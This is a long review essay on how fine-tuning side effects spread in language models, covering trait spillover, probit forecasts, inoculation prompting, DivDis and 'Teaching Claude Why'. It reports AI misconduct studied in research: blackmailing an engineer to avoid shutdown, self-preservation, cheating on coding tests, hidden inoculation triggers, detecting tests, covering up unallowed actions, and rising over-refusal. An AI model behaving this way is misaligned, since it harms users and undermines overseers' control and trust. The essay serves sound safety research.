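Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, raised 24 traits one at a time in language models and measured how the other 23 changed. The traits included cooperation, caring about animals, narcissism, power-seeking and claiming to be sentient. The researchers used three open models: Qwen3.5-9B, its base version from before chat training, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. To raise a trait, they fine-tuned a model on 50 answers that displayed it. They also tried instructions in a system prompt, worked examples in the prompt, and reinforcement learning that rewarded the trait.

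Another AI model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait under test. Many scores sit near the ends of such a scale, where a few points can be a large change, so Hunter and colleagues stretched the ends with a logarithm:

$$\ell(s) = \ln \frac{s + 0.5}{100.5 - s}.$$

A rise from 50 to 60 adds 0.40 to $\ell$, while a rise from 89 to 99 adds 2.14. The side effect of training trait $A$ on trait $B$ is then

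$$S(A \to B) = \frac{\bar{\ell}_B(\text{after training } A) - \bar{\ell}_B(\text{before})}{\sigma_B},$$

where $\bar{\ell}_B$ is the average over the test questions for $B$, and $\sigma_B$ is the standard deviation of $\ell$ across individual answers from the original model and its altered versions. A side effect of 1 means that the average rose by one standard deviation.

The researchers tried several ways of forecasting these side effects and compared them by rank correlation. The correlation is 1 when a forecast ranks all the side effects correctly and about 0 when it does no better than a random ranking.

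| Basis of the forecast | Correlation with the side effects of fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking the same model for the trait | 0.58 |
| The average side effect of training other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 |
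| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's forecast about itself | 0.24 |

The best method is closer to a trial run than a prediction, because someone has to train the other models first. It would still be useful if a small model could stand in for an expensive one. But all three models trained on the same answers, so some of their agreement may come from those answers. Hunter and colleagues point out that no natural answer displays only one trait, and that they cannot cleanly separate the examples' influence from the model's.

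In a side experiment with an earlier version of their tests, the researchers fine-tuned an older Llama model on answers that other models had written to neutral questions. When Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, Llama's traits shifted towards Qwen's, with a correlation of 0.90. When Nemotron wrote them, the correlation was no better than chance. A forecaster may therefore need to know which model wrote the training examples as well as what they are about.

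A system prompt is easy to try, which makes its correlation of 0.58 attractive. Claude's forecasts needed no experiment. Claude could read the test questions and scoring rules but not the results, and the researchers gave it ten different briefs. Most included a theory, such as that fine-tuning shifts the assistant's persona or that training picks out the simplest feature that fits the data, but two included none. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.35, and none of the theories clearly improved on the briefs without one. The persona account could be right about what causes emergent misalignment and still be too imprecise to predict particular side effects. Hunter and colleagues call it "directionally correct" but far from exhaustive.

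### Harmless traits with harmful side effects

Side effects were typically about a quarter as large as the intended change, but some were much larger. In all three models, training for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by an average of 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62. Training a model to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10, and even training in rule-based ethics raised it by 0.57.

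The forecast based on human psychology was that a more cooperative model would be more agreeable and care more about the user, but both traits fell by 0.52. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that the examples of cooperation fit both working for everyone's benefit and going along with what other people want. A model that learned the second concept would go along with harmful requests too.

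Some of the effect probably has nothing to do with cooperation. When Hunter and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on other traits, it complied more with harmful requests (by an average of 0.56), claimed sentience more (+0.72) and showed less care for the user (−0.99). The researchers call these common changes "drift", which here means a shift in behaviour that does not depend on the trait they trained. Fine-tuning on answers designed to encourage no particular trait moved the same three traits in the same directions, but by less.

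The common changes made Qwen3.5-9B more like its base version. Across the 24 traits, these changes correlated at 0.88 with the differences between the base model and the chat model, so almost any fine-tuning seems to undo some of the chat training. Wang and colleagues found that lost training cannot fully explain emergent misalignment. It explains more of the milder side effects here. A forecast that used only the average effect of training other traits did as well as the system prompt.

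Developers can't reliably find dangerous combinations in fine-tuning by working backwards, which would mean training a model to be power-seeking, seeing which harmless traits change, and then avoiding training those. Side effects would have to be symmetrical for this to work, and the effect of training trait $B$ on trait $A$ predicted the effect of training $A$ on $B$ with a correlation of only 0.18. For example, training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training for narcissism left honesty and humility almost unchanged. Side effects were more symmetrical in reinforcement learning, with a correlation of 0.56.

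Each combination of trait, method and model had only one run. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 classifiers showed how much a random seed can affect results outside the training data, so a single figure such as 0.84 is less reliable than the pattern across hundreds of pairs. Hunter and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests after any fine-tuning, however harmless its purpose, and their results support this advice even if some individual figures are wrong.

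### From one subject to another

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, asked a narrower question and got a more encouraging answer. They fine-tuned five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, then measured how often the models gave unsafe advice about other subjects, such as cooking and DIY repairs. They repeated this with sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), training on legal or medical questions. They varied the learning rate and other settings, so that some versions barely learned the behaviour and others showed it almost all the time.

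For each pair of subjects, the two rates approximately followed

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}}) = \alpha + \beta\, \Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}}),$$

where $p_{\text{trained}}$ is the rate of the behaviour in the subject used for training and $p_{\text{new}}$ is its rate in the other subject. The function $\Phi^{-1}$, called the probit transform, turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50 per cent into 0, 84 per cent into about 1 and 16 per cent into about −1.

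Take an invented intercept of $\alpha = -0.5$ and slope of $\beta = 0.6$. If a model gives unsafe answers to 90 per cent of medical questions, the transform gives 1.28. The line then gives

$$-0.5 + 0.6 \times 1.28 = 0.27,$$

which converts back to about 61 per cent unsafe answers on the other subject. A model with a medical rate of 50 per cent would have a rate of about 31 per cent there.

Surprisingly, different models followed roughly the same line. When Mukherjee and colleagues pooled all five models, the line fitted each of their 14 main pairs of subjects with an $R^2$ of at least 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. The wide range of learning rates, from a hundred-millionth to a hundredth, partly explains this, because a line usually fits better when the points are spread out from almost no learning to almost complete learning.

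In a harder test, they fitted the line to four of the five models and used it to predict the rates for the fifth. A score of 0 means the predictions were no better than guessing that model's average every time, and a negative score means they were worse. The median score was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. Of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, 7 had negative scores.

The high score for sycophancy is less impressive than it looks, because the models were about as sycophantic in the new subjects as in the one they trained on, so predicting the same rate everywhere would have worked well. Unsafe advice spread less evenly, and one model sometimes departed from the shared line. When the models were trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16, while the other four had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. Using their line to forecast OLMo's behaviour would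 have greatly overestimated how fast its medical advice worsened.

The rates also depend on the rules used to grade the answers. Mukherjee and colleagues graded 547,156 answers under two sets of rules. They classified 25.4 per cent as unsafe under their own rules, but only 4.3 per cent as misaligned under the rules from the original work on emergent misalignment. Both sets of grades produced a line, so the relationship seems robust, but a developer could not apply a line from one set of rules to rates from another.

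### Training only the later layers

Most training settings moved a model along the line without changing the line. These included weight decay, which discourages large weights, and low-rank fine-tuning, which restricts the kind of adjustment that training can make. Developers who use them to reduce unsafe DIY advice would mostly do so by teaching less of the original behaviour too. Soligo and colleagues obtained narrow misalignment with a penalty that acted on answers in other fields, whereas weight decay does not distinguish between fields.

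The choice of layers did change the slope for unsafe advice. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three neighbouring layers at a time. From medicine to DIY, the slope was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. Training the last three gave a shallower slope in all ten pairs of subjects, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model.

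A shallower slope does not always mean less spread. Suppose both lines have an intercept of −0.5. At a medical rate of 90 per cent, the forecast for DIY is about 62 per cent with the early layers and 49 per cent with the late ones. At a medical rate of 10 per cent, it is about 10 per cent with the early layers and 17 per cent with the late ones. The real intercepts may differ, but the example shows why the researchers claim a benefit only once the model has learned the behaviour well.

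They do not know why the layer matters. When they pushed the model's internal activity towards unsafe answers without changing its weights, the middle layers had the strongest effect, and the slope did not fall steadily with depth. For sycophancy, choosing early or late layers made little difference. Later layers again gave shallower slopes when they trained a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, so the same technique could also limit the spread of something developers want the model to learn.

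### Do the two studies conflict?

Hunter and colleagues conclude that generalisation "remains hard to predict", while Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that it often follows a simple line. The two groups asked different questions. Mukherjee and colleagues measured how far a chosen behaviour spread to other subjects, whereas Hunter and colleagues chose a trait and looked for changes in other traits.

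A company that fine-tunes a model to be more cooperative when it handles refunds might use a suitable line to estimate how cooperative the model will be when it handles complaints. The line would give the company no reason to check whether the model has also become more willing to help with harmful requests. Hunter and colleagues' results give a reason to check, but they don't reliably predict the size of the change.

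The two studies' findings about training methods are also compatible. Mukherjee and colleagues found that settings mattered little, but they varied them within supervised fine-tuning. Hunter and colleagues found different side effects when they switched from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning, which is a much bigger change.

The general shift towards the base model, which was important in Hunter and colleagues' results, explains little of the unsafe advice. Mukherjee and colleagues compared models trained on bad medical advice with matching models trained on good medical advice. The models trained on bad advice gave unsafe DIY advice at rates 34 to 96 percentage points higher, so most of the effect came from the content of the medical advice.

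A correct forecast of a model's overall rate of misalignment can still miss changes in specific behaviours. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates can differ markedly in which behaviours changed, and that a low overall rate can hide a large shift in one of them. For example, two models could fall at the same point on Mukherjee and colleagues' line, one because it recommends dangerous tools and the other because it tells people to skip permits.

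Both methods also need results from other tests. Drawing a line from medicine to cooking requires that someone has already tested other models on cooking. Li and colleagues' measure of distance from the training data doesn't require a fine-tuned model, but it predicts where a known kind of misbehaviour will be strongest, not which new kind will appear. None of these methods would have shown the experts in the survey that they should test a model trained on insecure code with questions about dictators.

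### What developers' tests can show

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes three approaches: fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, which deliberately puts a model's alignment under stress. OpenAI acknowledges that each has shortcomings.

Fixed tests cover the failures somebody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) adds that test questions tend to come from situations where problems have already occurred, so a test's failure rate may be a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use. Models can also often detect that they are being tested.

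A model's belief about what a test is for can affect its behavior more than knowing that it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling them that they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them the test's correct purpose raised their success rate substantially, and telling them a wrong purpose lowered it. A poor result may therefore mean that the model misunderstood the test, and a good result may depend on a hint that real users won't give.

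Outsiders have begun to check how much such tests capture. In November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described plans for a six-week review. Staff from Transluce, which investigates how AI systems behave, would work at OpenAI and examine its tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

To test models under conditions closer to real use, OpenAI replays recent conversations from users who allow this. It removes the old model's last answer, has the new model write another, and counts the failures. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, the company registered forecasts for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, and it made similar forecasts for earlier models after the fact. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The replays would also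 have revealed a failure that had no dedicated test, in which GPT-5.1 used a browser tool as a calculator and presented this as a search.

This improves on asking experts, but it works by making the test cases resemble those the model will soon handle. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a sample of a million has about a 10 per cent chance of containing it, but a billion conversations would contain about 100 such failures.

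The replayed conversations also come from people who were talking to an older model. In the releases OpenAI studied, changes in what users asked caused less of the error than imperfect imitation of the live system, such as web searches that returned different results. That could change with a much more capable model, because people would bring it tasks they had never thought of giving the last one, and OpenAI would have no earlier conversations about those tasks to replay.

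## What keeps a learned concept close to the intended one?

Even when nobody can predict how a model will extend a concept, its developers can try to find out which extensions the training data allow. Suppose every labelled cow stands on grass and every labelled camel stands on sand. Ordinary training produces one classifier, and nobody knows whether it sorts by animal or by background until it is tested on a photograph such as a cow on sand. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train several classifiers at once. All must fit the labels, but the training pushes them to give different answers on unlabelled photographs. A person then labels a few of the photographs on which the classifiers disagree, and the developer keeps the classifier that got the most right.

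### Classifiers that disagree on purpose

The method, DivDis, uses one network that splits at the end into separate "heads", each with its own answer. Training makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_i L(f_i) \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(f_i, f_j) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i) \,\|\, p(y)\big).$$

Here $L(f_i)$ measures how badly head $i$ predicts the labels. The mutual information $I$ measures how much one head's answers on the unlabelled photographs reveal about another's. The last term penalises a head whose mix of answers on those photographs strays from an expected mix, such as half cows and half camels. The two $\lambda$s are weights the developer chooses.

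Rewarding the heads for disagreeing as often as possible could produce two heads that depend on the same feature. Suppose the unlabelled photographs show cows and camels, each on grass and on sand, in equal numbers. A head that sorts by animal and a head that sorts by background agree on half of them, and neither head's answers give any information about the other's, so $I$ is zero. $I$ takes its highest possible value, $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, when both heads sort by animal, and also when one sorts by animal and the other always gives the opposite answer. The heads in that second pair never agree, but both depend on the animal, so a person who had to choose between them would learn nothing about backgrounds. The last term prevents a head from fitting the labels but calling every unlabelled photograph a cow.

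Lee and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a standard set of pictures of water birds and land birds, after removing every training picture in which the bird and the background did not match. They scored each method by its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. DivDis with two heads scored 82.4 per cent. Two networks trained separately in the ordinary way scored 34.8 per cent, and using extra labels to pick the better of the two raised this only to 36.0 per cent, because neither network had learned to classify by the bird.

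DivDis needs few labels to choose between its heads. It selects the pictures on which the heads differ most and requests 16 labels by default, though in one experiment a single label was enough. With four labels, it did better than two retraining methods that used 128. It was also 90.4 per cent accurate at detecting tumours in images from a hospital that had supplied no labelled data, compared with 86.7 per cent for the best rival. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, its accuracy in the worst group was only 55.0 per cent. A rival reached 81.1 per cent in the worst group when the researchers tuned it with labels that identified the groups, but only 40.6 per cent without them.

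All this depends on unlabelled pictures in which one cue appears without the other. If every cow in the pictures is on grass, the heads have no pictures on which to give different answers. Goodman's "grue" is the extreme case, since nobody can collect photographs of emeralds from after time $t$.

### When the right rule is not a candidate

Aligned AI, a company that Stuart Armstrong co-founded, built a similar test from photographs of faces. In the labelled pictures, every happy face has the word "happy" written on it and every sad face has the word "sad", so the expression and the word fit the labels equally well. The unlabelled pictures include faces whose expression and word don't match, and the system has to find both rules. The test is a small version of Hibbard's problem with smiles. A person who sees a smiling face marked "sad" can tell at once which rule was meant.

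But if the people who supplied the labels were interested in happiness, neither rule is right, because unhappy people smile for photographs. The mismatched pictures would still lead somebody to choose the expression rule over the word rule, and the system would then count posed smiles as happiness, and presumably Yudkowsky's microscopic smiley faces too.

The scores can give some warning that no head has learned the intended rule. Suppose one head sorts pictures by background and the other by watermark, and neither is the intended rule. They are scored on 16 pictures where they give opposite answers to a yes/no question. One of them must be right on each picture, so the better head gets at least 8 right however bad both rules are. If each is right half the time by luck, the better one gets 12 or more right in about 8 per cent of trials. DivDis keeps the best head whatever its score. The intended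 rule ought to get nearly all 16 right, so a developer could add an option to reject every head when even the best one scores low.

Using more heads also helps. In a toy problem with points on a plane, Lee and colleagues trained 20 heads, which together covered the whole range of straight boundaries that fitted the labels. We can't check for full coverage with "happiness", because nobody can list the rules that fit the labels. Armstrong's concept extrapolation has the same problem.

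### Asking, and the price of asking

DivDis asks its questions once, before anybody uses the classifier. A more cautious system would keep all its candidate rules and stop to ask whenever they disagreed. If two rules disagree on 5 per cent of 10,000 photographs, that is 500 questions instead of 16. And the number climbs as the system considers more readings. With 20 alternative rules, each of which departs independently from the main one on 5 per cent of photographs, the system would have a question about

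$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

of them. The person answering might as well sort the photographs by hand.

Whether a question is worthwhile depends on the stakes as well as the doubt. If the system is right with probability $p$, a mistake costs $L$ and a question costs $c$, it should ask when

$$(1 - p)\,L > c.$$

Suppose a question takes a minute of someone's time. If deleting the wrong file would waste an hour, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above one in 60. If the mistake takes two minutes to undo, the agent should ask only when it is more likely to be wrong than right. Liang and colleagues' coding agents were told to stop asking about small chores and applied that request to payments too. They accounted for the time a question takes ($c$) but not for the loss from a mistake ($L$).

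An agent also has to detect that a case is unfamiliar. The CoinRun agents showed no sign of hesitating between the coin and the wall, and a system that is confident in a single rule will not ask whether the rule is right. Changing the grading, or strengthening the push towards abstaining inside the network, makes a model more likely to answer "I don't know", but neither is enough by itself for the model to identify when it should. Sometimes the person has no answer either. If an assistant asks the council whether scooters count as vehicles, the decision stays with the council but may take a long time.

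### Telling a model to misbehave

Other remedies keep the ambiguous data and try to control what the model learns from it during fine-tuning. For example, a developer might use reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French, to teach a model to answer in French without making it reckless. Filtering out the reckless answers would leave nothing to train on.

Inoculation prompting, which two teams introduced in 2025, adds an instruction requesting the bad behaviour to the training examples, then removes the instruction when training ends. It resembles Betley and colleagues' classroom control, in which the user asked for insecure code. A crude calculation shows why it might work. If the examples call for one unit of recklessness and the instruction alone brings the model to 0.8, training has to add only the missing 0.2, and that 0.2 remains when the instruction is removed. MacDiarmid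 and colleagues, cited in *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026), found that the method cut misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90 per cent in Anthropic's production training.

By the same arithmetic, the instruction should fail to help when it has no effect on the model, because training then has to supply all of the behaviour. The instruction has no effect when a model refuses to produce hate speech even on request, when it lacks the ability in question, or when it is a base model that follows instructions unreliably. During reinforcement learning, the instruction can also make matters worse, because the model writes its own answers and the instruction steers it towards bad ones.

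More subtly, the model may learn to misbehave when a prompt resembles the inoculation prompt. Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that even a superficial resemblance could bring the suppressed behaviour back. Riché and colleagues found the same, with triggers that included prompts that shared the inoculation prompt's keywords, copied its structure or negated it. A company that deploys such a model with a firm warning against the bad behaviour could therefore trigger that behaviour.

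This affects how to interpret the 75 to 90 per cent, because a test that never mentions the trigger will make the behaviour look gone. Diluting the bad examples with harmless ones has the same defect. The DeepSeek and GPT-4o models seemed aligned until their instructions mentioned coding. These common fixes may do more to narrow the conditions for the bad behaviour than to remove it. That still helps if the conditions are rare, but insecure code was already a problem for programmers, who routinely mention coding.

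### Blocking a concept, or lending it

Concept ablation fine-tuning works on the network's internal activity. Researchers first find the directions that represent an unwanted concept. During training they remove whatever part of the activity lies along those directions. For a single direction $u$ of length 1, the activity $a$ becomes

$$a' = a - (a \cdot u)\,u,$$

so if $u$ points straight up, the activity $(3, 4)$ turns into $(3, 0)$. Training then cannot use the concept to explain the examples and has to find some other way to fit them. Nadaf's experiment with Qwen2.5-14B used the same principle and shows what it can cost, since the blocked model gave no misaligned answers but did not learn the narrow behaviour either. When the blocked directions carry something the task needs, the task suffers too.

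Riché and colleagues propose giving the model the unwanted trait temporarily during training. They use LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that a developer can train and detach without changing the rest of the network. They train the first, called an inoculation adapter, only on examples of the unwanted trait, which can come from an unrelated source. They then freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on data that mixes wanted and unwanted traits. Because the first adapter already supplies the unwanted trait, training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. Once the second is trained, they discard the first.

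One of the nine tests used the reckless sports advice. The inoculation adapter had been trained on ordinary chats rewritten to be egregiously misaligned, which were not chosen for any connection to sport. The finished Qwen2.5-7B model kept about as much of its French as it did with inoculation prompting, and gave fewer misaligned answers.

Another test used an ability that no prompt could bring out. The training answers were French text written in a cipher that moved the first letter of each word 7 places along the alphabet, the second 8 places, and so on, so that "oui" became "vcr". Without a safeguard, the model began to learn the cipher, a little more with each increase in data. Inoculation prompting did not prevent this. With the adapters, the model learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher, although that training contained no ordinary French words.

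Plain inoculation adapters also left fewer and much weaker hidden triggers than inoculation prompting did, but they kept less of the wanted trait. In two variants, training could turn the borrowed adapter down on some inputs. These variants kept more of the wanted trait but suppressed less of the unwanted one, and the variant that kept the most also had several hidden triggers. Averaged over the nine tests, the adapters offered the best trade-offs, ahead of concept ablation, but Riché and colleagues do not claim to know how large the advantage is because the uncertainty is wide.

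The weakest method overall was a KL penalty for departing from the original model on neutral text. Soligo and colleagues had used a similar penalty to confine bad medical advice to medicine, and it worked very well. The two results are consistent, because a penalty on all spread is enough when the only aim is to stop a lesson from spreading. Training only the later layers also works to some extent for that aim. But a developer who wants the model to speak French everywhere needs one lesson to spread and another not to, and this kind of penalty restricts both.

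Another limit of both inoculation and ablation is that somebody has to name the unwanted trait beforehand. Before 2025, nobody fine-tuning a model on insecure code would have thought to inoculate it against praising dictators, and OpenAI did not know it was teaching its models to like goblins.

### Explaining why

A different approach is to give the model a fuller version of the concept from the start. Anthropic's work on this began with a test in which Claude 4 models did badly. The test gives an AI agent in a fictional company a goal and an unethical way to achieve it or to avoid being shut down, such as blackmailing an engineer. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the main cause of the misbehavior was a gap in the training. Claude had learned to behave well almost entirely from chats, and in a scenario with tools and a plot it seems to have relied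 on what it had learned about AI systems from stories. It misbehaved significantly more when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

Training the model on thousands of examples in which the assistant behaves well when faced with similar temptations helped surprisingly little. Training was much more effective when the examples also explained the good behaviour.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misconduct in three tests |
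|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Assistant resists a similar temptation | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Assistant resists and reasons about its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Assistant advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% or less |

Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write the better-reasoned answers under an additional instruction, for example to be open about its uncertainty and to defer to people on the final decision. They deleted the instruction before training. The table's last row shows the advice training mentioned at the start, in which the model never faces a temptation itself. It matched the results of training on the largest set of temptations with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and it did better on a broader audit of the model's behaviour.

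After drafting each answer, Claude reread the relevant part of its constitution and rewrote the answer to fit. This step mattered far more than the others in preparing the advice. Without it, misconduct was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no extra training. The researchers read this as evidence that models learn more from reasons than from actions. That is plausible, but a rewrite can change the advice itself as well as the reasons for it, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

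They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which AI characters behave well, none of them about blackmail. Together these cut one model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In a smaller Haiku-class model, the improvement from the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Even so, the trained models answered "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?" differently, and Claude Opus 4.5 still did. A model can therefore learn a lot about its intended character without fully applying it to itself.

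In a related experiment, Li, Wichers and colleagues (*Model Spec Midtraining*, 2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a written set of principles, and then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which principles the documents had discussed. The method makes use of underspecification, because the examples fit several sets of values and the documents influence which set the model learns from them.

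### Rewarding good judgement in one field

OpenAI tested whether good behaviour spreads from one subject to others, as bad behaviour does in emergent misalignment. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues listed fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model invent difficult conversations that called for them in twelve fields. In one, a user has lost the data from a chemistry experiment 45 minutes before the report is due. Each conversation had its own marking criteria. The researchers replaced 5 per cent of a model's usual reinforcement learning with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one given only the usual training and the same amount of computing.

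The new model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment, safety and health advice, and its scores across all 53 were 9.1 percentage points higher on average. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. In a stricter version, the additional conversations were all about health, and the model improved on 17 of 19 tests about other things. On coding tasks that can only be passed by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400, even though none of the health conversations were about code.

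In the most informative control, the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded answers for general helpfulness and following instructions. None of ten representative tests improved significantly, compared with seven under the original reward. So practice on difficult situations was not enough, and the improvement depended on the standard used to score the answers.

The new model did better partly because it was more cautious. It refused 23.9 per cent of requests in the alignment tests, against 13.2 per cent for the comparison model. In everyday chats, both models refused rarely, but the new model's rate was nearly twice as high, at 2.7 per cent against 1.5. Refusals do not explain all of the gain, because the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at cases where both models answered.

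How much of the gain carries over to real use is less clear. The average improvement was 3.6 points on the 16 of 53 tests that drew on real user traffic. Given the overall average, the other 37 must have averaged about 11.5. The tests on real traffic may have had less room for improvement, but the difference is large enough that the overall average seems to overstate the gain in real use.

Training on good behaviour may also protect a model from later harmful training. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, a model without reinforcement learning lost 0.46 points (on a scale from 0 to 1) on general alignment questions, while the model with the beneficial training lost 0.07. Both became much worse at medicine. This comparison is less controlled than the others because the first model also lacked the ordinary reinforcement learning, which might have given some protection by itself.

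These results seem to conflict with those of Hunter and colleagues, who found that training for cooperation made models more compliant with harmful requests. A difference in methods could explain this. Hunter and colleagues used fifty answers that displayed cooperation but did not specify what kind. OpenAI's conversations covered fifteen traits at once, and the marking criteria listed the failures to avoid in each case.

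### Does alignment training generalise well or poorly?

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey, who works on the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside the company's models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey's complaint was that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He was writing seven months after Anthropic researchers reported that misconduct had fallen to almost nothing, and after OpenAI reported gains on most of 53 tests.

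The claims that training "often generalises poorly" and that it "can generalise well" conflict less than they seem to, because the work of Kutasov and colleagues supports both. They found poor generalisation in the approach that most people would try first. Training against the temptations lowered misconduct in the tests that resembled them, but not in separate audits. They warn that such training can even be harmful, since it makes the misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer elsewhere. Their good results came after they had tried many datasets, and other companies will copy the successful ones.

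Similar evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for training methods to correct ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, mostly in small models. The agents tried to improve results on three to five benchmarks for each failure, and their score was the geometric mean of the improvements. If a method closes 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 53 per cent but the geometric mean is zero, so a method has to improve results on every benchmark to score well. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the result did not generalise.

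Training a system to pass a broad range of tests therefore seems to matter a great deal. Many narrow rules can pass a single test, but several tests from different sources rule most of them out. The same problem arises when a system learns a concept from labelled photographs.

The reports differ on how long the improvements last and how far they reach. Anthropic did not test whether the agents' fixes last through the extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks that a commercial model undergoes. OpenAI measured improvement over a comparison model, but a model can improve a lot and still be bad. For example, a model that scores 0.400 for not cheating still cheats a lot. Lindsey wrote about models in use, and mentions cases where Claude and other systems carried out cyber exploits against real people and tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do.

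By then Anthropic had been using the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Lindsey's experience is probably the better guide to what a developer can expect from a new round of alignment training, and the successful experiments show what to try when the training goes wrong. The incidents do not prove that the training failed. Measuring how much it helped would require versions of the same models trained without it.
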